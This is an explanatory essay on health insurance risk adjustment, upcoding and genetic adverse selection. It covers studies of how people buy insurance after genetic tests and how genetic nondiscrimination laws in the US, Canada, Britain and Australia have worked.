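In practice, regulators adjust payments to insurers using a risk score based mostly on age, sex and the diagnoses that insurers report. Reimbursing actual costs would be simpler, but insurers would then have little reason to control them. Paying by diagnosis gives insurers a reason to report more diagnoses, a practice called upcoding. Suppose the government pays an insurer $8,000 a year for a 75-year-old with no recorded illness and $11,000 for one with diabetes. The insurer can send a nurse to test members at home and collect an extra $3,000 a year for each one diagnosed with diabetes, even if it provides no further care.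 Some of those members do have diabetes and may benefit from knowing, so the added diagnoses aren't necessarily false.

In a 2020 study, Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton measured upcoding by Medicare Advantage plans. Private plans might have higher risk scores because they attract sicker people, so Geruso and Layton looked at the average score of everyone on Medicare in each county. That average would stay the same if people only moved between private and traditional cover, but it rose as private plans gained members. They estimated that the same person's score would be 6% to 16% higher in a private plan.

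Insurers can also choose members whom the formula overpays for. Suppose half of the people with a diabetes diagnosis cost $6,000 and half cost $16,000. The payment of $11,000 is right on average, but an insurer that attracts the first half makes $5,000 on each of them. In 2014, Jason Brown and co-authors reported this pattern in Medicare, which had moved to diagnosis-based payments in 2004. Private plans began to enrol people with higher scores, but those people cost less than others with the same score. Brown and co-authors found no evidence that the new system had reduced overpayment.

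In March 2025 the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated that Medicare would pay private plans about $84 billion more that year than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. The commission attributed about $40 billion to coding and $44 billion to members who cost less than their scores predict. Insurers dispute its methods. A revised formula that took full effect in 2026 dropped some 2,000 diagnosis codes, so the share due to coding may have fallen.

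Solidarity therefore also depends on scores that change what they measure. Upcoding, a form of gaming, has a larger effect if the regulator refits the formula to the altered records. Suppose 100 people with diabetes each cost an extra $3,000, and insurers also record diabetes in 100 people with slightly raised blood sugar who cost nothing extra. The average extra cost of a diabetes diagnosis falls to $1,500, and a refitted formula pays that amount. The formula is accurate on average, but an insurer that records diabetes only in people who have it now loses $1,500 on each of them unless it offsets the loss by upcoding too.

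Medicare avoids this loop by fitting its formula to patients in traditional Medicare. For the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, the government fits the formula using records from the same insurers it applies to. Because payments between these insurers always sum to zero, an insurer that upcodes takes money from its competitors instead of from taxpayers.

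## What genetic tests could do to insurance markets

Rules that stop insurers from pricing by health work best when nearly everyone has to join or gets a subsidy. People can choose whether to buy life, critical illness or long-term care insurance, yet many countries ban or restrict the use of genetic test results by those insurers. A customer can learn from a test that they have a higher risk of illness, keep the result from the insurer and buy more cover.

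### Single genes and polygenic indexes

Some tests detect a mutation in one gene that has a large effect. A single faulty gene causes Huntington's disease, which gradually destroys movement, memory and judgement. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and carriers develop the disease unless they die of something else first. About one person in 10,000 has the disease. Mutations in the BRCA genes greatly raise the risk of breast cancer but don't make it certain.

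Most common diseases, including heart disease, diabetes and most cancers, depend on a very large number of genetic variants with tiny effects, as well as on how people live. A polygenic index adds these effects up:

index = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Each x is the number of copies of a variant a person has, and each b is a weight that researchers estimate by comparing the DNA of many thousands of people with and without the disease. The best indexes add up a million or more variants. Larger studies give more precise weights, so an index can improve while people's genes stay the same.

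Economists testing for adverse selection usually have to guess what customers know. A genetic test gives a customer specific information on a known date, and researchers can sometimes see both the result and what insurance the customer bought afterwards. Chance decides which children of a carrier inherit the gene, so those who do and those who don't should be similar in wealth and caution. If carriers buy more insurance after a test, the result is the most likely reason.

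### What people buy after a result

In *Genetic Adverse Selection*, Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009) used a study of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who had a close relative with Huntington's disease, usually a parent. None had symptoms or a test result when they joined. About 10% of the general population had long-term care insurance, compared with 25% of the people at risk and close to 50% of those who had learned from a test that they carried the gene.

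On average, the policies paid people with the Huntington's gene far more than they cost. An ordinary buyer could expect 82 cents back for each dollar of premium, compared with $2.40 for a 40-year-old with a 50% chance of carrying the gene and almost $4 for a known carrier. Application forms asked whether the person had been diagnosed with Huntington's but not about genetic risk or a parent's illness, so a healthy carrier could pay the ordinary price without lying.

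Only 91 people took the test during the study, and Oster and colleagues had to infer 67 of the results from later symptoms or from what people said about their own chances. The general-population sample was also much older, but adjusting for age made little difference. The best comparison is among people who were tested, where carriers of the gene were about 30 percentage points more likely to be insured than non-carriers. Still, about half of the known carriers had no policy, perhaps because they expected public insurance to pay for their care or thought an insurer would refuse them.

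A variant called APOE4 is far more common and far less decisive. About 15% of people have it, and one copy roughly doubles or triples the risk of Alzheimer's disease. *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's Disease And Its Impact On Insurance Purchasing Behavior* (Zick, Mathews and colleagues, 2005) reports on a randomised trial of 148 adult children of Alzheimer's patients. Researchers gave 46 of them a risk estimate based only on sex and family history. The others also learned their genetic result, and 48 of those had APOE4.

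Over the next year, eight of those who learned they had APOE4 (almost 17%) changed their long-term care insurance, compared with one of those who learned they didn't have it (2%) and two of those who weren't told (4%). The study's best-known figure, that people with APOE4 were 5.76 times more likely to change their cover, is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference between 17% and 4%. It narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and Zick and colleagues called their results "only suggestive". They found no significant changes in health, life or disability insurance.

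A second trial gave firmer support. Taylor, Cook-Deegan and colleagues (2010) reported in *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's And Long-Term Care Insurance* that 23.7% of participants with APOE4 changed their long-term care cover or planned to, compared with 8.7% of those with two copies of the most common variant. Some may not have carried out their plans. Everyone in both trials had a close relative with Alzheimer's and had volunteered to learn about their own risk, so the general public would probably react less strongly.

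### Why rare genes cost insurers little

A common variant that raises insurers' costs modestly can damage a market much more than a rare one that raises them greatly. Suppose 10% of ordinary people and 50% of carriers buy a policy, as in the Huntington's study, and a carrier costs the insurer ten times as much as anyone else. If one person in 10,000 is a carrier, the carriers' extra purchases raise the average cost of a policy by about 0.4%. If instead 15% of people have a variant that only doubles their cost, and half of them buy, the average cost rises by about 28%.

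*The Impact of Genetic Information on the Insurance Industry* (Macdonald and Yu, 2011) combined actuarial models of six rare single-gene disorders, including Huntington's and inherited breast cancer. The models followed people from affected families as they learned their family history, decided whether to get tested, bought insurance, fell ill and died. The extra cost to insurers exceeded 1% of premiums only in extreme cases.

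*Inherited Heart Disorders and Implications for Life Insurance and Health Insurance* (Haçarız, Kleinow and Macdonald, 2018) puts the worst-case cost at about 3%, for women in a small critical illness market where insurers could use neither genetic test results nor family history. In this case, people who knew they were at high risk bought cover at a rate of 25% a year, while everyone else bought at 1%. When insurers could use family history, the cost fell to 1.2%.

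Family history matters so much because it is usually the reason people take these tests. Doctors typically find the mutation in someone who is already ill, then offer tests to that person's relatives. About half decline, and about half of those who accept do not have the mutation. That leaves few people who have a bad result but no family history to report to an insurer.

Oster and colleagues estimated how common knowledge of genetic risk would have to become before it disrupted long-term care insurance. In their model, a single insurer stopped selling to ordinary customers once about 2.5% of the population knew they had a risk like that of a Huntington's carrier, or 5% under another assumption about demand. They estimated that the share would be about 0.1% even if everyone eligible for the relevant tests took them.

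In 2014 Bob Howard estimated for the Canadian Institute of Actuaries that if insurers were banned from using test results, people with positive tests would account for 12% of life insurance claim costs. He modelled 13 single-gene disorders, ignored family history, and assumed that 75% of people with a positive result would buy $1 million of cover. The 75% assumption is strong, since only about half of known Huntington's carriers had bought even long-term care insurance.

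Four inherited heart disorders caused three-quarters of the costs in Howard's model. According to Haçarız and colleagues, researchers had overstated how deadly the most common one was by counting people who survived a cardiac arrest or had a heart transplant among the deaths. At ages 30 to 59, the published death rate was 0.90% a year, but only 0.56% of people with the disorder died each year. Many young carriers already have a thickened heart muscle that a doctor can detect without a genetic test.

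### Polygenic indexes and critical illness insurance

Everybody has a polygenic index, including people from families with no unusual history of disease. Macdonald and McIvor (2009), in *Modelling adverse selection in the presence of a common genetic disorder*, warned that polygenic risk of breast cancer could cost insurers much more than rare genes. In their model, low-risk people who disliked risk enough stayed insured at a price that was poor value for them, but otherwise the market could almost disappear.

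The most detailed estimate comes from *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (2024, revised May 2026), by the economists Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér. They studied critical illness insurance because it pays out on diagnoses of specific diseases, many of which geneticists have studied closely. Their data came from about 447,000 people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a research project that links volunteers' DNA to their medical records.

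They modelled a policy that a person buys at 35 and that pays out if they develop a covered disease by 65. The insurer sees age, sex, weight, smoking, blood pressure, family history and other non-genetic facts. It puts everyone whose predicted risk on those facts is between 75% and 125% of the population average in the standard risk class, and charges them all the same price. Azevedo and colleagues then asked how widely risk varied within that class in four scenarios:

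- Customers know only the non-genetic facts.
- They also know their current polygenic indexes.
- They know a future index that is as accurate as a cautious estimate allows.
- They know a future index that is as accurate as a generous estimate allows.

The cautious estimate uses the share of variation in disease risk that geneticists can trace to commonly measured variants. For prostate cancer, this is 18%, compared with 9.9% for the current index. The generous estimate is 57%, from studies of how much more alike identical twins are than fraternal twins. It will be too high if identical twins also live more similar lives than fraternal twins do.

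Nobody can observe a future index, so Azevedo and colleagues treated the current one as the future one plus random error from imprecise weights. The error's share of the current index's variation is

1 − (variation explained now ÷ variation explained in future)

For prostate cancer this is 45% (1 − 9.9 ÷ 18) on the cautious estimate and 83% on the generous one. Because they knew the size of the error, they could simulate the future index each person might have.

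The average man in the standard class has a 5.2% chance of a prostate cancer diagnosis by 65, so an insurer expects to pay out $5,200 on a policy that pays $100,000 for a diagnosis. With the cautious future index, a man at the 5th percentile of risk would know that his chance was 0.4%, and a man at the 95th percentile would know that his was 16.5%. The insurer would expect to pay out $400 for the first man and $16,500 for the second but would have to charge them the same premium.

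The table gives the lowest implicit tax among the least risky 80% of the standard class, Hendren's measure of how much more the riskier buyers cost. Azevedo and colleagues report Hendren's figures as 7% to 35% for working markets and 43% to 83% for markets that had failed.

| Policy | No genetic data | Current index | Future index, cautious | Future index, generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, six diseases | 8.9% | 30.8% | 54.4% | 243.9% |
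| Women, six diseases | 9.0% | 26.7% | 45.6% | 145.6% |
| Prostate cancer only | 6.3% | 59.8% | 86.8% | 426.9% |
| Breast cancer only | 7.2% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 109.8% |
| Heart disease only | 6.3% | 17.9% | 64.9% | 134.2% |

If everyone knew their current genetic indexes, insurers could probably keep selling the six-disease policies, since the taxes on them would be in the range for working markets. With future indexes, the taxes would reach the level at which Hendren found insurers refusing to sell. Covering several diseases in one policy helps, because a person with a high risk of one may have a low risk of another.

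A genetic index does the most damage to an insurance market when it adds a lot to what the insurer already knows. Ordinary facts about customers explain about 37% of the variation in heart disease risk, and the current index adds only one percentage point. For prostate cancer, ordinary facts explain 23%, and the index adds more than eight points. A large implicit tax can involve little money. With future indexes, the implicit tax on a policy covering only Alzheimer's would exceed 1,000%, but the average customer has only about a 0.1% chance of a diagnosis by 65.

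### From risk to a market collapse

The implicit tax doesn't account for how much people want insurance, so Azevedo and colleagues built a separate model of a policy covering heart conditions, using an American survey of older people that asked about attitudes to risk. They calibrated it so that, without genetic data, 30% of the standard class bought cover and half of the premiums went on claims. When customers knew their current index, the share insured fell to 21.4%. With either future index, it fell to zero.

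In the model, the most a person will pay per dollar of cover, u, depends on their chance of a loss, p, and their dislike of risk, γ:

u ÷ (1 − u) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − 0.125)^(−γ)

The 0.125 is the share of their spending they would lose if they fell ill. Someone with a 25% risk and a γ of 8, a typical value in the survey, would pay up to 49 cents. Covering that person costs the insurer 51 cents (25 cents in expected claims and 26 cents in fixed costs), so they would not buy. Someone with the same risk and a γ of 10 would pay up to 56 cents and buy.

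In this model, insurance is worth only slightly more to customers than it costs, so a moderate rise in the average buyer's risk can push everyone out of the market. Azevedo and colleagues acknowledge that the high fixed cost makes the gains from insurance small. If customers valued cover more, the market would probably shrink more slowly, so its complete disappearance is less certain than the finding that future indexes would cause severe selection.

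Life insurance may face a similar problem later. Karlsson Linnér and Koellinger (2021), in *Genetic risk scores in life insurance underwriting*, found that the 10% of people with the highest total genetic risk had a median lifespan 2.6 years shorter, after adjusting for the factors underwriters usually consider. But current genetic risk scores still predict lifespan poorly.

### Take-up, other predictors and lapses

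The results so far assume that every customer knows their index. If only 10% did, there would be little selection, no matter how accurate the index was. If 50% did, the implicit taxes for the six-disease policies would be just below the range for failed markets on the cautious estimate and within that range on the generous one.

Very few people have taken predictive genetic tests so far. Actuaries Digital's *Thinking about life insurance through a genetic lens* puts the share in Australia at under 0.5%. That could change quickly, because companies already sell polygenic assessments, often for under $150, and Britain's National Health Service has begun trials that would tell millions of patients their polygenic indexes. The effect on insurance markets also depends on whether people act on their results. The Huntington's and APOE4 studies found that people changed their long-term care cover,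 but this is weak evidence about what a 35-year-old with a somewhat raised risk of heart disease would buy.

Insurers could respond by getting better at predicting disease without genetic data. If a new blood test revealed much of what a genetic index does, customers would have less private information. Azevedo and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon. Standard heart disease risk formulas from 2013 and 2023 perform about equally well, and many blood markers become informative only after a disease has begun. A machine-learning model trained on full medical records might do better, but a healthy 35-year-old's records contain few clues about a cancer that will appear at 60.

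Azevedo and colleagues also assume that customers keep their policies until 65, but many stop paying much earlier. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, half with a 10% chance of a claim and half with a 40% chance, and expects 200 to leave. If they leave at random, the remaining 800 make 200 claims. If people learn their indexes and all 200 who leave are low-risk, the remaining 800 make 230 claims, or 15% more. An insurer can therefore lose money on policies it sold before anybody took a test. Selection could be worse than the main estimates suggest because of these lapses, although high-risk people who can't afford their premiums will also leave.

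The results apply only to people of European ancestry, because researchers don't yet have comparably accurate indexes for others. A customer of another ancestry might learn less from a test but still pay a premium raised by other people's results.

### When a result leads to prevention

These calculations treat each person's risk as fixed, but someone who learns of a high risk of heart disease may start taking statins. If the drugs prevent a heart attack, the index was a self-defeating prediction. UK Biobank does not give participants their genetic results, so its records cannot show how people's risk changes once they know their index.

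Economists have studied when the option of preventive treatment makes a genetic test worth taking. Suppose half of a population has a risky gene, and a preventive treatment reduces a carrier's expected losses by $1,000 but does nothing for anyone else. For someone who hasn't been tested, the treatment is worth $500 on average.

| Cost of the treatment | What people do without a test | Average gain from testing |
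|---|---|---|
| $100 | Everyone has it | $50, because non-carriers stop paying for it |
| $500 | They could go either way | $250 |
| $900 | Nobody has it | $50, because carriers start having it |
| $1,200 | Nobody has it | Nothing |

A genetic test is worth most when its result would change what people do. David Bardey and Philippe De Donder showed in 2013 that if people must tell insurers their results, and insurers can see whether they take preventive steps, people test only when prevention is neither very cheap nor very expensive. Otherwise, the gain from testing is too small to justify the risk of a higher premium.

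Richard Peter, Andreas Richter and Paul Thistle (2017) modelled prevention that insurers can't see. They compared four sets of rules and found that a duty to disclose test results was best and a ban on insurers using them was worst. Both papers are theoretical, so they show how prevention could matter but don't measure how many people would take it up.

Trials suggest that people are more likely to respond to a genetic result by taking a pill than by changing their habits. Gareth Hollands and colleagues reviewed 18 studies in 2016 and found that telling people their genetic risk had little or no effect on smoking, diet or exercise. In a trial published the same year, Iftikhar Kullo and colleagues gave 203 people an estimate of their heart disease risk, with or without a genetic score. Six months later, 39% of those who got the genetic score had started statins, compared with 22% of the others,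 and the average level of harmful cholesterol was about 9 mg/dL lower in the group with the score. Larger trials of statins suggest that a difference that size prevents roughly 6% of heart attacks and strokes.

Screening can increase claims on critical illness insurance, because the insurer pays when a doctor makes a diagnosis. In a British study published in 2025, researchers invited men aged 55 to 69 with a polygenic index for prostate cancer in the top tenth to have a scan and a biopsy. Of the 468 who did, 187 had cancer. Early treatment may save some of their lives, which would help a life insurer. But nearly half of the cancers were low-risk and might never have caused symptoms, so a critical illness insurer that covered them would have paid claims it might otherwise have avoided. Some policies pay less, or nothing, for the earliest cancers.

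Suppose half of the standard class has a 15% chance of a claim and the other half has a 35% chance. Only the higher-risk half reacts to the news.

| What the higher-risk half does | Its chance of a claim | Implicit tax for the lower-risk half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 89% |
| Cuts its risk by 6%, as in the statin example | 33% | 79% |
| Cuts its risk by a fifth | 28% | 55% |
| Has screening that finds more disease | 40% | 115% |

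Prevention with the average effect seen in Kullo's trial would leave most of the selection in place, though that average includes people with low genetic scores, and those with high scores probably responded more. Prevention could save many lives even if it did little to steady the insurance market, and it would matter more for diseases with an effective treatment. When Oster and colleagues wrote about Huntington's disease, no treatment could slow it, so carriers could do little with a test result except plan.

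Fear of higher premiums can also stop people from taking a test that would help them. In Marginal Revolution's *Genetic Insurance* (2024), the economist Alexander Tabarrok revisits a 1994 proposal that people insure against a bad result before they test. If one person in 100 would test positive and face $50,000 in extra costs, a fair fee would be $500. Anyone with a bad result would receive $50,000 and could then afford insurance at the higher price. The proposal works less well for people who already have reason to worry. For a person whose parent has Huntington's, the fair fee for the same payment would be $25,000.

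## How genetic nondiscrimination rules have worked

Tabarrok's proposal would let people insure themselves against a bad test result, but governments have mostly chosen to stop insurers from using the result. The United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia all have such rules, but they differ in which insurers they cover, what counts as genetic information and what happens to an insurer that breaks them.

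### Four sets of rules

| Rule | Insurance it covers | What insurers may not do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (2008) | Health (the Act also covers employment) | Use genetic tests or family history to set eligibility or price | $100 a day per person affected for health plans; capped damages against employers |
| Florida's stricter state law (2020) | Life, disability and long-term care | Ask for genetic results, or refuse or surcharge a healthy person because of them | Discipline by the state's insurance regulator |
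| Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act (2017) | All kinds, and any other contract | Require a test or its result, or use a result without written consent | Up to C$1 million, five years in prison, or both |
| UK Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance (2018, replacing a 2001 agreement) | Life, critical illness and income protection | Use predictive test results, with one exception | None in law |
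| Australia's Act (2026) | Life, disability, critical illness and income protection | Ask for genetic information, or use it against the customer | Civil penalty of up to A$1.65 million, plus a smaller criminal fine |

The US Act, usually called GINA, doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, where a genetic result would be most useful to an insurer. Health insurers that must accept everyone and can't price by health have little use for such results. States can go further, and Florida's law covers all three (Society of Actuaries, 2021). Canada's Act applies to any kind of insurance (People's Law School, *Does my insurer have the right to see my genetic test results?*). PolicyAdvisor, an insurance broker, gives the maximum penalty as a C$1 million fine or five years in prison.

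Britain relies on an agreement between the government and the insurance industry. Its only exception lets insurers use a predictive test for Huntington's disease when someone wants more than £500,000 of life cover, according to *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia* (Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues, 2023).

From 2019, Australian insurers had a voluntary moratorium on asking for genetic test results, except from anyone who wanted more than A$500,000 of death cover, A$200,000 of critical illness cover or A$4,000 a month of income protection. The new Act, in force since 8 October 2026, applies whatever the amount of cover. *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (Cueto, 2026) reports a maximum penalty of A$1.65 million. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a law firm's blog, insurers also may not ask whether a customer or a relative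 has had a genetic test, plans to have one, or has been advised to have one. Customers may volunteer a result, but the insurer can use it only if doing so does not harm them.

The Australian ban does little for people who already pay a surcharge because of a genetic result. It applies to new policies, and to old ones only if somebody changes, extends or reinstates them. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, Jane Tiller, a genetics policy researcher at Monash University, told a Senate committee that these customers face an unfair choice between continuing to pay the surcharge and applying again when they are older and perhaps less healthy. The committee urged the government to work on the problem with insurers but recommended passing the bill as it stood.

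### Canada's ruling by five votes to four

Canada's Act came closest to failing. *Insurers lose genetic testing fight* (Goldberg, 2017) reports that it became law on 4 May 2017, after attempts to exempt insurers had failed. In Canada, the provinces regulate contracts and insurance, while the federal Parliament makes criminal law. Quebec's government asked its Court of Appeal whether Parliament had exceeded its powers, and in 2018 the court held that it had. The federal government agreed with Quebec, so a patients' coalition had to defend the Act on appeal.

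In July 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the Act by five votes to four. Three judges in the majority held that the Act protected people's control over intimate information, as well as public health. The other two relied on health, reasoning that people who lack that control may avoid tests that could help them. The four dissenting judges thought the Act regulated contracts, which is a provincial matter. The Act would have been found unconstitutional without the two judges who relied on health, so the ruling depended partly on the claim that fear of discrimination stops people from taking tests.

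GINA has been in less danger. In 2017 a House of Representatives committee approved a bill that would have let employers charge workers more for withholding genetic information from wellness programmes, but it never became law. Courts can't strike down the British Code because it isn't a law, although insurers could in principle withdraw from it. The Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage* notes that Britain still relies largely on this voluntary approach.

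### Whether insurers comply

The best-known lawsuit under GINA concerned employment, not insurance. In 2015 a jury in Atlanta awarded two warehouse workers about $2.2 million because their employer had tested their cheek swabs to find out who was leaving faeces in the building. Workers file a few hundred GINA complaints a year with the federal employment regulator, a tiny fraction of its caseload. This may be because employers obey the law, or because people rarely find out why they lost a job.

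To study what insurers ask, a team at McGill University identified 34 eligible life insurers and obtained application forms from 16 of them, according to Research2Reality. *Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act has only had a limited impact*, published in The Conversation, reports that only four companies told applicants not to submit genetic test results.

The other forms could still draw out a result. If a form asks about all medical tests in the past five years, an honest applicant who has had a BRCA test will probably list it, and the insurer can argue that it never required the result. McGill University's *McGill study finds that some Canadians may still be at risk* (2024) describes such broad questions as a way to work around the ban. The forms don't show whether underwriters use or discard the genetic results they receive.

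The evidence from Australia's moratorium is stronger because some customers described what happened to them. Monash University's *Laws needed to prevent gene-based life insurance discrimination* reports that a government-funded study found cases in which insurers asked about genetic testing after promising not to, and that customers had no effective way to get redress. Pension industry research from 2021 found that about 10% of people who disclosed a genetic result were refused cover or got worse terms. Some may have wanted more cover than the moratorium's limits, in which case the insurer kept its promise.

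*Uninsurable because of a genetic test* reports on interviews with 27 Australians, some of whom said insurers had ignored steps they had taken to reduce their risk. The paper adds that insurers had a legal duty to take such steps into account. Suppose a woman with a BRCA mutation has an operation that cuts her chance of breast cancer from 60% to 5%. An insurer that still bases her premium on 60% is charging her for the risk she would have had without the operation.

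The Actuaries Institute's *Genetics and life insurance* argues that the research behind the Monash report does not firmly support the report's call for a ban, though it accepts that some findings show a need for action. The Monash researchers recruited many participants through patient groups, whose members are more likely than most people to have had a bad experience.

The new Act makes breaches easier to prove. An insurer breaks the law if it asks for protected information, even if the answer doesn't affect the price, and it remains responsible if it outsources the underwriting. Customers can also complain to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (Libatique, 2026, *Brokers take note as AFCA gains power to hear genetic testing complaints*). After two months, it is too early to judge whether insurers comply.

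### The tests that people don't take

In 2018, in the best study of whether such laws encourage testing, the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker compared how many people had genetic tests for cancer risk under different American state laws. Laws against discrimination by employers and health insurers had no detectable effect. Testing was more common where patients controlled whether anybody could pass on their results, and less common where they had to sign a consent form explaining the privacy risks.

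The lack of an effect doesn't show what a ban on using results in life insurance would do, because the state laws studied dealt with employers and health insurers. Few people had taken these tests at the time, so a modest increase would also have been hard to detect. But the finding about consent forms suggests a difficulty for any such law, because a doctor who tells patients that insurers aren't allowed to use the result also tells them that insurers might want to.

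In an Australian study of families affected by bowel cancer, the proportion of people who declined a genetic test more than doubled when researchers told them that the result could affect their insurance. In a Canadian study, *Breast Cancer Risk Estimation and Personal Insurance*, 22 of the women surveyed, or 63%, said they would be reluctant to have a genetic screening test if insurers could see the result. Unlike the people in the Australian study, these women were answering about a hypothetical test.

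When Australia's Parliament debated the ban, the minister responsible cited another Monash study, this one on genetic testing. More than half of the people who dropped out did so because they worried about getting affordable insurance, according to LSJ (2026), a magazine for lawyers. The importance of that figure depends on how many people dropped out. If 10,000 people joined and 100 left, insurance worries put off more than 50 people, or about 0.5% of those who joined. If 2,000 left, they put off more than 1,000.

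A nondiscrimination rule can reassure only people who know about it. Tiller and colleagues surveyed Australians who had taken or been offered a genetic test. Of the 340 who answered a question about the moratorium, 286 had never heard of it. Of the 54 who had, 42 said it had no influence on their decision about testing. American surveys also show that few people know much about GINA, and some who have heard of it wrongly believe that it covers life insurance.

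Fear of genetic discrimination by insurers may be out of proportion to the danger. *Genetics and Personal Insurance*, a study of Canadian genetic counsellors, notes that documented refusals and surcharges were limited to a few well-known inherited conditions that carry a very high risk of disease. But the fear can do harm even if insurers would never have acted on a test result.

Suppose 200 people each have a parent with a mutation that causes bowel cancer, so about 100 of them carry it. A carrier has a 50% chance of cancer without regular screening and a 20% chance with it. If 40 of the 200 refuse the test because of insurance, about 20 of them are carriers who won't know they need screening. About ten of those carriers would get cancer without screening, compared with about four if they were screened.

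This is a performative effect, because the prospect of a score has changed the outcome even though no insurer has scored anyone. Claims from these families will also be higher than they would otherwise have been, so a model trained on them will assign a higher risk to a family history of bowel cancer. The insurer can't tell from its records that fear of insurers caused six of the cancers.

*Life Insurers and Genetic Information Questions and Answers* (2026), from the American life insurers' trade body ACLI, encourages people to join genetic research but says it is best to buy any cover they need first. The two friends in the earlier example also did best by buying insurance first. The advice is sound for a 40-year-old with a mortgage and a steady income, but a 22-year-old with no children has little reason to buy life insurance. The 22-year-old can either put off a useful test for ten years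 or take it and risk a higher premium later.

### Forecasts of higher premiums

Before Canada passed its law, the Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2014) warned that a ban could raise term insurance premiums by 30% for men and 50% for women. Term insurance pays out if the customer dies within a fixed period. The forecast came from Bob Howard's model, which assumed $1 million policies.

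*Will insurance costs rise dramatically if anti-genetic discrimination bill becomes law?* (Yellin, 2017) cites the actuaries' paper as saying that a ban limited to policies of up to $100,000 would have only a "limited and gradual" effect, while a limit of $1 million would have a substantial one. Insurers had offered to ignore genetic results on new policies of up to $250,000, which they said would cover more than 85% of applications. Parliament instead passed a ban with no upper limit.

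Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that a ban would not seriously threaten the industry, according to Advisor.ca's *Does this genetic testing bill threaten the insurance industry?*. *The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban*, a study for the commissioner's office, found that the damage is limited if insurers all sort customers in similar ways and applicants don't hold much private information that bears on their risk. Widespread use of accurate polygenic indexes would break the second condition.

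Nine years after the ban passed, Canadians can still buy term life and critical illness insurance. It is less clear whether the ban raised premiums, because no published study appears to have compared prices before and after it. Such a comparison would need to account for changes in interest rates and death rates, which also affect life insurance prices.

The forecast was that men's premiums would rise by 30% and women's by 50%, which would raise women's premiums by about 15% relative to men's (1.5 ÷ 1.3 = 1.15). Interest rates affect both sexes' premiums in much the same way, so a shift of that size would suggest that the ban was the cause. If the ratio barely moved, the forecast was probably wrong, or insurers expected it to be wrong.

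Jacques Boudreau, who chaired the Canadian actuaries' committee on genetic testing, argued that other countries had not waited long enough to see the resulting claims, because people with a gene such as the one for Huntington's may not fall ill for 20 years or more. He added that Europeans buy less individual life insurance than North Americans, and often for shorter periods. Both points limit what anyone can learn from Britain, where insurers have sold policies under similar restrictions since 2001.

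But insurers set the premium on a 20-year policy from the losses they expect, so a company that believed the forecast would have raised its prices for new customers soon after 2017, without waiting for claims. It might have held back if its competitors did.

In the United States, the Society of Actuaries (2018) found that a ban on using genetic test results could have a material effect on life insurers. It adapted Howard's model, so its result does not independently support the Canadian forecast. Florida may eventually provide better evidence, because life insurers have been under a ban there since 2020 but use genetic results in most other states.

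The trade body for Australian insurers supported the new ban, and insurers did not fight it. Financial advisers were more worried. Their association told the Senate committee that somebody with a bad genetic test result can now buy as much cover as they like, and that other customers may eventually pay for it.

### Other routes to the same information

An insurer that can't use a genetic test may still learn something similar from family history. GINA bars health insurers from using family history, but the Florida, Canadian, British and Australian rules let life insurers ask about it. A healthy man whose mother has Huntington's disease can therefore pay more for life insurance because he might carry the gene.

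An applicant whose parent has Huntington's can escape the surcharge by taking the test and volunteering a good result, but this raises the average risk among those who stay silent. Suppose 100 adult children of people with Huntington's apply for life insurance, and 50 of them carry the gene. If nobody has taken the test, each has a 50% chance of carrying it. If 40 have taken it and the 20 with good results volunteer them, those 20 get the ordinary price. The other 80 still include all 50 carriers, so their average chance rises to 62.5%. If everyone had taken the test, only carriers would stay silent.

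The Australian Act allows insurers to use favorable genetic test results because doing so doesn't harm the people who volunteer them. But an insurer can then legally charge more to customers with a family history who don't share a result, by resetting their price to match their claims.

An insurer can also infer a genetic test result from a person's medical care. Suppose 10,000 women in their thirties have no diagnosis of cancer, and 50 carry a BRCA mutation. Twenty of the carriers know it and have yearly breast scans, and 30 women who are not carriers have the same scans for other reasons. A woman who has yearly scans has a 40% chance (20 in 50) of being a carrier, compared with 0.5% for the whole group. An insurer that knew only about the scans could charge her almost as if it had seen a positive test result.

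The Australian Human Rights Commission and Tiller asked for a clause to stop insurers from inferring genetic risk from check-ups, medicines or preventive care. Another submission proposed that the ban cover risk scores based on genetic data. The Senate committee thought many of the suggestions fitted the bill's purpose but doubted that they were necessary. It relied on the government's power to change the definition by regulation and on a review every five years.

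Life insurers in every country may consider a disease that a doctor has diagnosed in an applicant. Australia's government tried to clarify the boundary between genetic risk and diagnosed disease in draft regulations that list 14 inherited conditions. According to the Treasury's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026), a positive test for Lynch syndrome, which raises the risk of bowel cancer, is protected information, but a diagnosis of the cancer itself is not.

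### Predicting disease without a genetic test

Machine-learning models can estimate a person's risk from ordinary medical data. In 2025 Artem Shmatko and co-authors described Delphi-2M, which is built much like the models behind chatbots but learns which diagnosis tends to come next, and when, instead of which word. They trained it on the records of about 400,000 people in UK Biobank, then tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without adjusting it.

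Delphi-2M estimates the risk of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past diagnoses, age, sex, weight, smoking and drinking. It uses no genetic data. Its average AUC was about 0.76 in Britain and 0.67 in Denmark. Its developers built it for medicine, but an insurer with access to similar records could train a model of the same kind.

Such a model could not detect that a healthy 30-year-old carries the Huntington's mutation, because nothing in the person's own medical history would distinguish them from a non-carrier. It could pick up some inherited risk in a 55-year-old who has had high blood pressure, gout and a minor stroke, because genes may have contributed to all three. The insurer would then be charging for that risk without any genetic information.

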